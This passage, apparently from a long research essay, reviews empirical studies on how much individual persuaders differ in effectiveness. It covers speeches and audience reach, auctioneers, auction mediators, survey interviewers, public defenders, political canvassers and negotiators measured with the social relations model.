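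When researchers study charisma, they usually mean devices such as metaphors, stories and contrasts, which a speaker can practise or a speechwriter can supply. The experimenters could vary the number of these devices, so at least part of what audiences call charisma is a technique people can learn. The gain from the devices is similar to what the call-centre agents got from exchanging advice, but it is a gain over an ordinary speech, so it doesn't show how far the most gifted speaker would outdo an average one using the same devices.

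The result may also be fragile. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* describes an attempt to repeat the field experiment with 118 participants and speeches on video. Financial rewards again raised output, but charisma did not. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the researchers suspected that the workers had too little in common with the people the charity helped. If they were right, charisma depends on the fit between speaker, cause and audience, so a speaker who moves one crowd may not move another.

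### Reach and the effect on each listener

None of these estimates shows a speaker who is thousands of times as persuasive as anybody else. Differences that large in the number of people persuaded come from reach, the number of people a speaker addresses. If a broadcaster changes the minds of 6% of 10 million listeners and a local speaker changes the minds of 5% of 1,000, the broadcaster persuades 600,000 people and the local speaker 50, a ratio of 12,000 to 1. Audience size accounts for a factor of 10,000 and skill for a factor of 1.2. A historian who saw only the totals would probably remember the broadcaster as a far more skilled persuader and overlook the local speaker.

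Selb and Munzert estimate that Hitler spoke to an average of about 1,900 people per appearance before the 1928 election and about 18,500 in the period before July 1932. He may have become a better speaker with practice, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in four years.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, makes the same argument about online content. The most widely seen items often reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical ones, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message that reaches a hundred times the usual audience has fifty times the impact of one that is twice as persuasive but reaches only the usual audience. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this as a possible limit on AI persuasion, because even a system that argues brilliantly has to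 reach people to persuade them.

A related idea in marketing is that a few "influentials" shape public opinion by swaying an exceptional number of their peers. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested this idea with computer simulations of people influencing one another. Under most of the conditions they tried, large cascades of influence depended mainly on a critical mass of easily influenced people. Influentials made a big difference in a few kinds of network, but Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* reported that these were unlikely to resemble the real world. Dodds compared the spread of ideas to a forest fire. The comparison also suits orators, whose effect depends on how receptive the audience is, much as a spark's effect depends on how dry the forest is.

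Simulations depend on their assumptions, but there is also evidence from real networks. In *Everyone's an Influencer*, Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) tracked 74 million events in which links spread among 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in 2009. The largest cascades tended to start with users who had many followers and had been influential before, but the researchers could not reliably predict which user would start a large one. People can pass on a link without changing their minds, so this is evidence about reach more than persuasion.

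### The speakers nobody remembers

If success is that hard to predict in advance, a list of people who succeeded will contain many who were mainly lucky. Suppose that 100,000 people want to lead a mass movement, and that the most gifted 1% each have a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, ten times the chance of anyone else. About 10 of the 1,000 gifted speakers will become famous and 990 will remain unknown. About 99 of the other 99,000 people will also become famous, so more than nine in ten of the famous leaders will come from outside the gifted group.

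History books cover the 109 and leave out the rest. Worse, people usually judge a leader's eloquence by the success it is supposed to explain. Selb and Munzert complain that many historians infer the power of Hitler's speeches from his party's election results.

One partial remedy is to compare the same speaker at different times. Hitler campaigned for more than a year before the 1928 election, and his party got less than 3% of the vote. Coughlin began in the 1920s with programmes for children and turned to politics when the Depression came and frightened listeners wanted someone to explain it. The men's talents can't have changed as much as their circumstances did, although by the Depression both had also gained experience and a following.

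### Is building an audience a skill?

Defenders of the great orators can argue that drawing an audience of millions is part of their skill. The novelist Wallace Stegner, whom Wang quotes in the American Economic Association interview, wrote that anyone who turned the dial past Coughlin's voice "almost automatically returned to hear it again". Keeping people listening is a form of persuasion, and so is getting donors and organisers to help. An experiment that gives every speaker the same number of listeners doesn't measure these abilities.

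The reply is good, and it means that measures of the effect per listener probably understate what some people can do. But a speaker can gain a huge audience without a huge talent for attracting one. If two speakers each start with 1,000 listeners, and one's audience grows by 5% a week and the other's by 3%, after two years the first will have about 160,000 listeners and the second about 22,000, a sevenfold difference from a slight advantage in appeal. The same gap would appear if the faster growth came only from a better time slot.

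There is a little direct evidence about Hitler. Selb and Munzert point out that his speeches may have helped raise money, recruit members or make the party look energetic, none of which would necessarily show up in the local vote. They found that party membership did not develop differently in the places he had visited than elsewhere over the following years, but their membership samples were too small to show whether people joined in the days after a speech.

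## Auctioneers, mediators, interviewers and lawyers who receive cases by chance

Hitler's party planned his tours and Coughlin picked his stations, so researchers needed elaborate statistics to separate the speaker's effect from differences between audiences. In some ordinary jobs, the employer removes much of this difficulty by assigning people at random. A public defender's office may assign new clients by lottery, and a survey agency may do the same with the households its interviewers visit. Over many cases, every worker then meets about the same mix of easy and difficult people, so a lasting difference in results must come from the worker.

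These studies have no comparison group of people whom nobody tried to persuade, so they can't show how many times as persuasive as average the best workers are. They can still show how many percentage points higher the best workers' success rates are, because each worker deals with about the same share of people who would have agreed anyway.

### Auctioneers

*Bid Takers or Market Makers?* (Lacetera, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 850,000 wholesale used-car auctions run by 60 auctioneers at one company. The company did not assign cars to auctioneers at random, so the researchers compared similar cars from the same seller and adjusted for the day, time and auction-house lane of each sale.

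An auctioneer one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of a sale by 2.3 percentage points, according to Lacetera and colleagues' *Online Appendix for "Bid Takers or Market Makers?"*. Shrinkage lowered this estimate only to 2.2 points, because most auctioneers had sold thousands of cars. Differences between auctioneers explain only about 0.2% of the variation in whether a particular car sells, a smaller share than batting skill explains of the result of a single turn at bat. Over a year, however, the best auctioneers earned the auction house up to $25,000 more than the worst, according to the American Economic Association's *Economists really understand auctions* (2016).

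Shift changes provide a check on the assignment. Two auctioneers usually share a lane and swap every 30 or 60 minutes, so they face much the same crowd. When Lacetera and colleagues compared auctioneers within a lane and day, they got nearly the same ranking for the chance of a sale. Neither auctioneer probably had much easier buyers than the other, although the turns were not assigned at random.

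At a second company, the raw sales rates of 24 auctioneers who sold cars for dealers had a standard deviation of 13 points. Adjusting for the identity of the seller cut it to 4.9 points, and the full set of adjustments cut it to 4.4. Most of the apparent difference in skill came from whose cars the auctioneers were selling.

The ranking of auctioneers also persisted. Lacetera and colleagues compared results from 2007–09 and 2010–13 for 49 auctioneers with at least 2,000 cars in each period. Their test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.6 for the chance of a sale and 0.7 for speed. An auctioneer whose sales rate was 5 percentage points above average in the first period could expect to be about 3 points above average in the second. The company's subjective ratings agreed with the sales rates about as well as the sales rates in the two periods agreed with each other.

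The spread between auctioneers in sale price, relative to the car's estimated value, was $42 per car, or $32 after shrinkage. By that measure most of the spread was real, but the correlation between the two periods was practically zero. The spread may come from lasting differences in the cars each auctioneer happened to sell during those years. It may also arise because only sold cars have a sale price, so an auctioneer who manages to sell more of the undesirable cars may look worse at getting a good price.

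Good auctioneers seem to succeed mainly by keeping a fast pace. The American Economic Association's summary attributes their success to faster auctions and a sense of urgency among bidders. In internet-linked auctions at the second company, auctioneers with higher sales rates also took more bids per second, while their opening prices made no visible difference. That comparison covers only 16 auctioneers, and eager bidders also make an auction faster.

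### Mediators on the telephone

If the bidding on a car stops below the seller's secret minimum, an auction house employee tries to negotiate a deal by phone. The employee tells the seller the highest bid, and the seller can accept it, name another price or give up. If the seller names a price, the employee calls the buyer, and the calls continue until someone accepts or quits. Larsen, Lu and Zhang's *Mediation in Bargaining* (2020) reports a useful trick that one of these mediators described. The seller was willing to take $3,200. The mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600, and the buyer refused to pay more than $3,200. The mediator then told each of them that the other had accepted their offer.

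The later version of the study, *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021), covers 78,950 negotiations handled by 119 mediators at six auction houses. The houses want as many sales as possible, so the natural measure of a mediator is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. The average was 56%. The mediator at the 25th percentile closed a deal in 41% of negotiations, and the one at the 75th percentile did so in 75%.

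Part of that gap came from differences in the cases mediators received. Each seller usually had a regular contact at the auction house, who handled the negotiation if available. Otherwise somebody else took the call, and for cars sold by dealers, no fixed rule decided who. Large companies selling fleet and leased cars got their regular contact more often than dealers did, and they reached a deal 75% of the time, compared with 45% for dealers. To test whether assignment was random, Larsen and colleagues checked whether features of a negotiation predicted how well its mediator did in other negotiations, and found that they did slightly. Better mediators tended to get cars with higher auction prices and lower seller minimums, as well as buyers and sellers who were more agreeable to begin with.

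After adjusting for these features and for each buyer and seller, the gap between mediators at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 22 percentage points. Randomly shuffling the outcomes among mediators, to measure the effect of luck alone, produced a gap of only 6 points. Since the average was 56%, a mediator at the 75th percentile closed about 67% of deals and one at the 25th about 45%, a difference of about 50%. The proportional gap between call-centre agents was almost the same.

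The adjustments listed for these estimates do not include which of the six houses handled the car, so differences between the houses could still be mistaken for skill if the buyer and seller adjustments did not account for them. A seller's regular contact may also do well with that seller because they know each other, a real advantage that would not help with a stranger.

Larsen and colleagues estimate that a mediator one standard deviation better closes 32 percentage points more deals. If skill followed a bell curve with that spread, a mediator two standard deviations above average would close 120% of deals, which is impossible. The percentiles are a better guide to the spread. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is 22 points, which under a bell curve implies a standard deviation of about 16 points, and removing the noise hardly changes it. The 32-point figure probably reflects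 some badly measured mediators, since the sample includes people with as few as 50 negotiations and the model also estimates an effect for every buyer and seller.

A rougher calculation gives a lower standard deviation, about 11 points. The bottom third of mediators closed 46.5% of deals and the top third 70.4%, and on a bell curve the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. These averages give more weight to mediators with many negotiations, whose skill is easier to measure. A reasonable range for the standard deviation is therefore 11 to 16 points, or five to seven times the spread among auctioneers.

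It is unknown whether the mediators' ranking lasts, because Larsen and colleagues did not compare one period with another. The ranks stayed similar when the researchers changed the adjustments, but those comparisons reused the same negotiations and therefore the same luck. The 2020 version offers some indirect evidence, since mediators who had been in the job longer closed more deals. The gain was 8.4 points for being in the job 2.7 times as long. The text gives this as the gain for each extra year, but the calculation used the logarithm of time in the job. Mediators may learn from experience, or the weaker ones may leave.

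The best mediators got agreement early. In the first call, the seller accepted the auction price 34% of the time with a mediator from the bottom third and 67% with one from the top third. When the first call failed, negotiations under the top mediators were less likely to continue. Larsen and colleagues calculated that raising the bottom third's first-call success to the top third's level would alone be enough to match the top third's overall results. They found no reliable difference between mediators in the prices cars sold for.

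This looks like persuasion, although a mediator might also do well by quickly spotting hopeless deals and spending little time on them. It is less clear why mediators differ so much more than auctioneers. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the rules of an auction leave little room for personal influence, while bargaining can end in many different ways. A mediator also talks to each side privately and controls what each one hears. But mediators were assigned less randomly and handled far fewer cases each, so some of the larger spread could be error.

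### Survey interviewers

Before asking any questions, a survey interviewer has to persuade a stranger to take part. West and Blom's 2017 synthesis of research on interviewers separates this task from others such as making contact, asking the questions and processing the answers (abstract in the University of Mannheim's *Free access to West and Blom (2017)*). Interviewers can affect the results at every stage, but getting people to cooperate is the part that resembles canvassing or selling.

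The ideal test is an interpenetrated design, in which the survey agency assigns addresses to interviewers at random, regardless of location. It is rare because interviewers would have to travel all over the country. *Interviewer effects on non-response propensity in longitudinal surveys* (Vassallo, Durrant and colleagues, 2014) describes a compromise used in the second wave of the British Household Panel Study. The agency assigned households to interviewers almost at random within pools of two or three neighbouring areas. Campanelli and O'Muircheartaigh found no sign that cooperation differed between areas. They found differences between interviewers, but these were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

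Vassallo and colleagues studied a survey of British families with children in which households were assigned to interviewers less randomly. It covered 275 interviewers and 5,932 households that had taken part the year before, and about 8.5% of cases ended in a refusal or an unproductive interview. Most interviewers worked in more than one area and every area had more than one interviewer, so the researchers could estimate the effects of interviewers and areas separately. The area had little effect once they accounted for the interviewer.

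Interviewers accounted for 7.8% of the variation in households' underlying reluctance. The statistical model assumes that a household refuses when its reluctance passes a threshold. Measured by yes-or-no outcomes, as in the baseball example, the interviewers' share would be about 2%.

The share fell to 4.6% when Vassallo and colleagues adjusted for the households, their history in the survey and whether they had a new interviewer. It fell to 1.3% when they also adjusted for the interviewers' own characteristics, such as experience and personality. This second drop was most of the total fall, but it doesn't mean that the interviewer was unimportant, because those characteristics are part of what makes an interviewer good. The odds of a refusal were about three times as high for interviewers in the lowest grades as for the most senior. They were nearly twice as high for interviewers who said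 they expressed themselves easily as for those who rated themselves poorly on this.

*Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection* found a far larger share. Almost half the variation in whether people completed a written questionnaire, given to them as part of a health interview survey, lay between interviewers. The paper notes that this is strikingly higher than in other studies. If the share is measured on the same scale as in Vassallo and colleagues' study, an interviewer one standard deviation above average would raise a 50% completion rate to about 86%. The variation between interviewers could reflect great differences in persuasiveness, but it could also arise if some interviewers skipped the questionnaire or failed to explain it.

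### Public defenders

The Clark County public defender's office in Las Vegas assigned incoming felony cases to its lawyers at random. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) used the random assignment to compare the lawyers and found substantial differences that case characteristics could not explain. Clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience spent 17% less time locked up, on average, than clients of a first-year lawyer. Neither the lawyer's gender nor law school made a detectable difference.

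The 17% is a difference between the averages of two groups, so the best and worst individuals must be further apart. Cases were assigned by chance but experience was not, so the difference may not come from learning on the job. Veterans would also do better if weaker lawyers left the office sooner.

Lawyers' cases are the most cleanly randomized of the four jobs, but their results are the least direct measure of persuasion. Most American felony convictions come from guilty pleas, so the main person a lawyer has to persuade is often the prosecutor. Another is the client, who decides whether to accept the offer. A lawyer can also get a shorter sentence by finding a witness, spotting an unlawful search or knowing which offers are unusually good. Prosecutors and judges deal with the same lawyers repeatedly, so a veteran may also benefit from a reputation for being reliable or willing to go to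 trial. Abrams and Yoon's 17% combines all of these effects, and courtroom persuasion could account for a large part of it or hardly any.

### What a better worker would add

For auctioneers, mediators and interviewers, the spread can be converted into the gain from replacing an average worker with a better one. On a bell curve, a worker at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above average, and one at the 99th is 2.33 above. The figures are gains in the chance of a sale for auctioneers, gains in the chance of a deal for mediators, and reductions in refusals for interviewers.

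| Workers | One standard deviation better | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 auctioneers, main company | 2.2 pp | 3 pp | 5 pp |
| 24 auctioneers, second company, dealers' cars | 4.4 pp | 6 pp | 10 pp |
| 16 auctioneers, second company, internet-linked sales | 8.5 pp | 11 pp | 20 pp |
| 119 mediators | 11–16 pp | 14–20 pp | 26–37 pp |
| 275 interviewers | about 3 pp | 3–4 pp | 5–6 pp |

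The figures for the second company include some noise. For the interviewers, the bell curve applies to the households' reluctance. Their lower figures come from the estimate adjusted for differences between households. The public defenders are missing because a gap between experienced and new lawyers doesn't show how much individual lawyers differ.

Someone at the 99th percentile beats the average by 10 percentage points or less, except among mediators and the small group of internet-linked auctioneers. A mediator at that level would close about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many deals as an average one. This is close to the 1.7 times estimated for the best of a hundred call-centre agents, assuming performance follows a bell curve. For interviewers, the size of the gap depends on whether one counts participation or refusals. The best would raise participation from 91.5% to about 97%, an increase of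 only 6%, but this would cut refusals by more than half.

Nearly everyone in this group was willing to take part again, which also limits what the interviewer study could show. Even an interviewer whom nobody refused would beat the average by only 8.5 points. Skill may matter more when people are reluctant. Larsen and colleagues found that the best mediators had the greatest advantage in negotiations that were unlikely to succeed, although this too is partly to be expected if almost anyone can close an easy deal.

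None of these studies shows that skill has a heavier tail than a bell curve. The main company's auctioneers come closest to a test, because they had so many cases. Their plotted effects run from roughly 4 points below average to 6 above, and a bell curve would put the best of sixty about 5 points above. At the second company, an average auctioneer sold 37% of dealers' cars, so an exceptional one could have sold far more. A single auctioneer who could sell every car would have raised the standard deviation to about 13 points, three times what Lacetera and colleagues found.

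Only the mediators show any hint of a heavy tail, since their reported standard deviation of 32 points is twice what the spread of the middle half of the group implies. But their success rates average 56% and can't exceed 100%, so any estimate that puts a mediator more than 44 points above average must be an error. The interviewer study offers no evidence either way, because Vassallo and colleagues' model assumed that interviewers' effects follow a bell curve.

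## Field experiments with political canvassers

The studies of auctioneers, mediators and interviewers could not show how many people would have agreed without any persuasion, and each worker chose their own words. In a field experiment with canvassers, researchers can address both problems by deciding what each canvasser argues for and setting aside some voters whom nobody tries to persuade.

### The 2009 referendum in British Columbia

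In May 2009 the Canadian province of British Columbia voted on whether to replace first-past-the-post elections with the single transferable vote (STV), in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members. In *The Elements of Political Persuasion*, Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson describe an experiment they ran with the Yes campaign in Greater Vancouver.

The canvassers were activists aged 19 to 63, about two thirds of them women. The researchers sent them along random routes in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and told them what to say at each door. The canvassers learned scripts but kept their usual manner. Some households, the comparison group, heard only the date of the referendum. Because a canvasser had knocked on their doors too, the people in this group were the same kind of people as those who heard the campaign's case. Other households heard that STV would make results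 fairer, or that it would give voters more choice and make politicians more accountable. Some also got a flyer with an endorsement by one of four public figures, and some got the endorsement without any argument. Two to four days later, interviewers who did not know what each household had heard asked people how they planned to vote.

The plan was for 24 canvassers to each visit 12 households a day for nine days, or 2,592 households in all. But the campaign struggled to find enough canvassers, and they reached only 1,044 households. Of the people interviewed, 478 said how they meant to vote.

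The campaign's case raised the share planning to vote Yes by about 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of 2 to 18. Arguments and endorsements had similar effects, about 6 points each. The accountability argument had a larger effect than the fairness one, but that difference could easily have been chance.

To test whether some canvassers were more persuasive than others, Dewan and colleagues removed the effects of the messages and endorsements from the answers, averaged the results by area, and checked whether the averages depended on who had canvassed there. The canvasser's identity explained 3% of the variance in Yes intentions across these averages, or 5% when the canvassers had an argument to make. If all the canvassers had been equally persuasive, results at least this strong would have occurred 23% and 15% of the time. Dewan and colleagues concluded that persuaders' individual characteristics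 had not played an important role.

### What 478 answers could have missed

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. About 356 of the 478 people had heard the campaign's case. If all 24 canvassers took part, that is about 15 yes-or-no answers per canvasser, so luck alone would give their results a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

Dewan and colleagues used simulations to check the power of their test. They gave simulated canvassers true effects drawn from a bell curve and counted how often the test produced a result as weak as the real one. This was very unlikely if the standard deviation between canvassers was above about 25 points, but reasonably likely if it was below about 20. At 12.5 points, it happened about half the time.

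A standard deviation of 12.5 points would be very large compared with an average effect of 10 points. A canvasser one standard deviation above the mean would add more than 22 points to the Yes vote, and about a fifth of canvassers would lose votes for their own side. The best of 24 canvassers would have an expected effect of about 34 points, more than three times the average. An experiment with an even chance of missing variation this large can rule out enormous differences between canvassers, but not differences as large as the campaign's effect.

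The best guess from the data is smaller. But as with batting averages, a share of 3% to 5% can still reflect a meaningful difference in skill. The totals suggest that each area average rested on only two to four answers per canvasser. If so, the shares correspond to a standard deviation of very roughly 4 to 8 points, which is more than the spread among auctioneers at the main company and less than the spread among mediators. The data are also compatible with no spread at all.

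The experiment also left out much of the range of human persuasive ability. All the canvassers were committed enough to volunteer, and the same people had trained them. A shy or hostile canvasser would probably have done worse, and a gifted one free to choose their own approach might have done better.

### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

An earlier experiment, which Humphreys also worked on, seemed to show the opposite. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) randomly assigned leaders to discussion groups in a national public consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe and looked at what each group ended up supporting. According to Dewan and colleagues, which leader a group had often predicted up to half of the variation in outcomes. Humphreys and colleagues wrote that "leaders matter profoundly".

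Dewan and colleagues went back to those data to put both experiments on the same scale. They estimated that the standard deviation between leaders averaged 34 points across nine yes-or-no questions, and their own test would almost certainly have detected a spread that large. However, the estimate is shaky because they also report a standard deviation above 50 points for seven of the nine questions, which would make the average at least 39.

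Even if the leaders' effects were this large, they might not reflect differences in skill. The canvassers in Vancouver all wanted a Yes vote, whereas the leaders in São Tomé came from the political elite and had their own opinions. If half the leaders favoured a policy, half opposed it, and each moved their group's support by 34 points toward their own view, the standard deviation between leaders would be 34 points even though all of them were equally persuasive.

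The leaders could also choose their arguments. Dewan and colleagues suggest that this may explain the contrast, and they offer two readings of their result. Individuals may matter little, so a campaign can test its messages centrally and give the best one to anyone. Or good persuaders may be good because they know what to say and when to say it, in which case a script removes their advantage. The call-centre experiment supports a mixture of the two. The best agents did know better what to say, but their colleagues could learn much of it in a few meetings.

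The studies also measured different outcomes. In Vancouver, an interviewer questioned people at home days after the canvasser's visit, whereas the São Tomé study recorded the position a group took in a discussion run by the leader. Someone who runs a meeting can decide which proposals get time and when the discussion ends, so a group may record a view that many of its members don't hold. Humphreys and colleagues wrote of the policies that participants "ostensibly" supported. Group results also contain less individual noise than single answers, which raises the share of the variance due to the leader.

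Dewan and colleagues considered another explanation, that the leaders in São Tomé were much better educated than the people they led. If this explanation were right, canvassers should have differed more in their effects on less educated voters. The data showed no sign of this, but only about a quarter of respondents were in that group.

A later experiment suggests that leading a discussion does not by itself give someone great influence. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters in Tanzania to discuss how the country should use its new natural gas revenues. The discussions changed people's opinions on several policies, but there was no evidence that the choice of facilitator mattered. Facilitators at such events usually try to stay neutral. If these facilitators did, the contrast with São Tomé is consistent with leaders there having pushed their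 groups in different directions.

### Does it help to resemble the voter, or to listen?

Another way to look for differences between canvassers is to test whether a trait that should make someone persuasive does so. Many campaigners believe that voters are more open to people like themselves. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight American experiments with 6,139 participants. In six, researchers randomly matched canvassers with voters, and the canvassers went door to door to talk about transgender rights, immigration or abortion. The other two used video calls between Democrats and Republicans who had no training in persuasion.

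In a small survey of academics and campaign professionals, 80% expected canvassers to have more effect on voters of their own race. In the canvassing experiments, the average conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations, and the effect was only 0.007 larger when the canvasser and voter shared a race. The results for age and gender were also close to zero.

The best estimate is that canvassers who shared a voter's race were 7% more effective than those who didn't. The upper end of the 95% range was 0.06 standard deviations, which would make them about 60% more effective. Broockman and colleagues point out that even an effect that large would be too small to justify the cost of matching. Their data provide much less evidence about canvassers who match a voter in race, gender and age at once, because only 5% of pairs did.

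Listening seems more promising, since a canvasser does it during the conversation. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro and colleagues (2025) had professional canvassers hold ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. A random half of the conversations included a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. Separately, the researchers randomised whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement to the other person's opinions.

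The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the conversation, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

This result shows that an observer could easily misjudge a canvasser. A supervisor who listened to the calls, or asked voters afterwards whom they had liked, would probably have picked the good listeners as the most persuasive. Studies that ask people how persuasive they find a message have the same problem. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* reports which kinds of writer produce arguments that readers judge persuasive, but those may not be the arguments that change readers' minds.

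### Paid callers and volunteers

In early experiments on voter turnout, phone calls from volunteers got more people to vote, while calls from commercial phone banks had no effect. These results don't support the idea that experience matters more than resemblance or manners.

In *Quality Is Job One*, Nickerson (2007) suspected that volunteer callers had outperformed professionals because of the quality of their calls, and tested this with more than 100,000 people during the 2002 congressional elections. Professional callers who used a conversational script at an easy pace raised turnout, and volunteers lost their advantage when their calls were less conversational. The difference between the two groups came mostly from how their organisations had told them to make the calls.

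Ha and Karlan's *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls* similarly found that an interactive script got more people to vote than a standard one, in an experiment in North Carolina and Missouri in the week before the 2004 election. When callers also asked people to mobilise their neighbours, the interactive script was about as weak as the standard one. Both experiments measured turnout, and reminding a supporter to vote is easier than changing an opponent's mind.

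### Can professionals tell which message will work?

People who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups were no better than members of the public at predicting which political messages persuade, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). Both groups predicted how well various messages would persuade, and the test covered 172 messages on 21 political issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reported that neither group did much better than chance. This is some evidence against the idea that good persuaders are good because they choose the right argument.

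This makes it less likely that political professionals know what persuades people. They may seldom get the chance to learn, because a consultant whose candidate wins can't tell which leaflet helped, if any did. A call-centre agent, by contrast, finds out within minutes whether a pitch has worked.

But choosing a message in advance for the whole public differs from choosing one during a conversation. A canvasser at the door can ask what worries the voter, notice that an argument isn't working and try another. Someone could be very good at this but poor at ranking a list of messages. The averages for the two groups could also hide a few individuals who predict well. And if most of the messages had about the same effect, the differences would have been too small for anyone to rank them accurately.

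### Why general elections hide good canvassers

General elections are a poor place to look for exceptional canvassers. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. They estimated that a phone call or visit in the last two months before an American general election added 0.58 percentage points to a candidate's support, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.50 to 1.66. They found no sign that the effect varied between studies.

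Their explanation is that by then most voters have heard the arguments and know which party they prefer. Campaigns do change people's minds in primaries and referendums, where voters have no party label on the ballot to guide their choice.

Low-quality canvassing probably doesn't explain the tiny effects. Kalla and Broockman ran their own experiments with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. The same staff wrote all the scripts, but the results depended heavily on the contest and on when the researchers measured them.

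| Contest | Measured | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Democratic mayoral primary, 2015 | About a week later | +11 pp |
| Washington state legislature, special election, 2015 | Soon after the visit | +6 pp |
| Washington state legislature, special election, 2015 | After the election | +2 pp |
| US Senate in Ohio, visits in August and September 2016 | Soon after the visit | +6 pp |
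| US Senate in Ohio, visits in August and September 2016 | Around election day | 0 pp |
| Governor of Missouri, autumn 2016 | Soon after the visit | +1 pp |
| Democratic candidates in Florida, autumn 2016 | Soon after the visit | −2 pp |

Only the three immediate effects of 6 points or more are clearly different from zero. A canvasser who had worked in Philadelphia in 2015 and Florida in 2016 would have appeared highly persuasive in the first campaign and ineffective in the second. Anyone who compares two canvassers from different campaigns could likewise mistake a difference between the campaigns for a difference in skill.

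Small average effects also make it very hard to tell canvassers apart. Suppose the average canvasser moves 0.58% of voters and the best moves three times as many, 1.74%. A researcher would need nearly 30,000 conversations from each canvasser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a contest where voters are evenly divided. At a dozen a day, every day, that would take more than six years. Researchers can cut the number by surveying voters beforehand, as Kalla and Broockman did, but even a tenth as many conversations would take eight months. In a typical primary, where the average effect is about 4 points, detecting the same threefold difference would take about 600 conversations per canvasser.

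The averages could also conceal a few exceptional canvassers. If one canvasser in twenty moved 10% of voters and the rest moved nobody, the average effect would be half a percentage point, close to what Kalla and Broockman found. At the upper end of their range, that one canvasser's effect could be as large as 33 points. If some canvassers put voters off, the best could have even larger effects. The absence of variation between studies doesn't rule this out, because each study averages over a team, and teams can have similar averages even when their members are very different.

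One experiment may show exceptionally persuasive canvassers. Kalla and Broockman estimated an effect of about 21 points when candidates canvassed door to door themselves. The 95% range runs from 0.3 to 41, and one large result among so many experiments may well be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that candidates are unusually eloquent, because they are also the only canvassers who can let voters meet the person they are being asked to elect.

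In the autumn of 2016, Working America used earlier experiments to identify voters who were open to persuasion and sent its canvassers to them, which may have improved its results. Kalla and Broockman estimated that these visits added almost 3 points to support for its presidential candidate in Ohio, but found no gain in that race in North Carolina. These estimates come from comparing contacted and uncontacted voters over time, which is less reliable than random assignment. If the Ohio gain was real, it was due partly to how Working America chose which voters to visit.

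## Negotiators tested against many opponents

In a negotiation, unlike in the canvassing experiments, both sides are trying to persuade each other, so the price they agree on depends on both. A seller who gets a high price may be a skilled bargainer or may have met a buyer who gives in easily, and a single negotiation can't show which. Researchers therefore have each person bargain with several opponents, usually in a *round-robin*, where everyone in a small group negotiates with everyone else.

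### Separating a negotiator from the opponents

To analyse a round-robin, psychologists use the *social relations model*, developed by David Kenny. It splits each result into five parts:

**outcome = average + negotiator's effect + opponent's effect + pairing effect + error**

In symbols, Xᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ, where Xᵢⱼ is what person *i* gets when bargaining with person *j* and m is the average result. The negotiator's effect, aᵢ, is how much more than m person *i* gets from opponents in general. The opponent's effect, bⱼ, is how much more than m people in general get from person *j*, so it is high for someone who concedes easily. The pairing effect, gᵢⱼ, is any lasting effect of this match that the first three terms don't predict, and eᵢⱼ is luck.

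Suppose four invented negotiators split $100 each time they meet. Each row shows what one person got.

| | From Dora | From Eli | From Fay | From Gus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | – | $73 | $79 | $46 | $66 |
| Eli | $27 | – | $56 | $79 | $54 |
| Fay | $21 | $44 | – | $73 | $46 |
| Gus | $54 | $21 | $27 | – | $34 |

Dora averaged $16 more than an even split. That slightly overstates her skill, because she never faced herself and so had weaker opponents than everyone else did. In a group of four splitting a fixed sum, multiplying by three quarters corrects for this. Dora's effect is therefore +$12, Eli's +$3, Fay's −$3 and Gus's −$12. Because one person's gain is the other's loss, each person's effect on an opponent's result is the same number with the sign reversed. This may not hold when a deal can make both sides better off, since some people do well both for themselves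 and for whoever they deal with.

The model predicts that Dora would get 50 + 12 + 12 = $74 from Gus, but she got $46. Perhaps Gus's stubbornness provokes her into mistakes she makes with nobody else, or perhaps she had a bad day. Across all twelve results, individual effects account for 44% of the variance, and pairing and luck account for the other 56%. Because each pair met only once, we can't tell how much of that 56% is due to pairing and how much to luck.

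### How consistent are MBA students?

Hillary Anger Elfenbein, a professor of organisational behaviour at Washington University in St. Louis, and four colleagues ran a study like this with nearly 150 MBA students and published it in 2008. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes it in *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* Each student negotiated with every other member of a group of four or five, with a different exercise each time, such as a merger or the purchase of a car. The researchers scored how much value each student created and how much they claimed for themselves.

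Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores. (The Program on Negotiation's *individual differences in negotiation* gives 49% for what appears to be the same study, but 46% is the figure for performance scores.) Because the exercises differed, this consistency reflects more than skill at one kind of deal.

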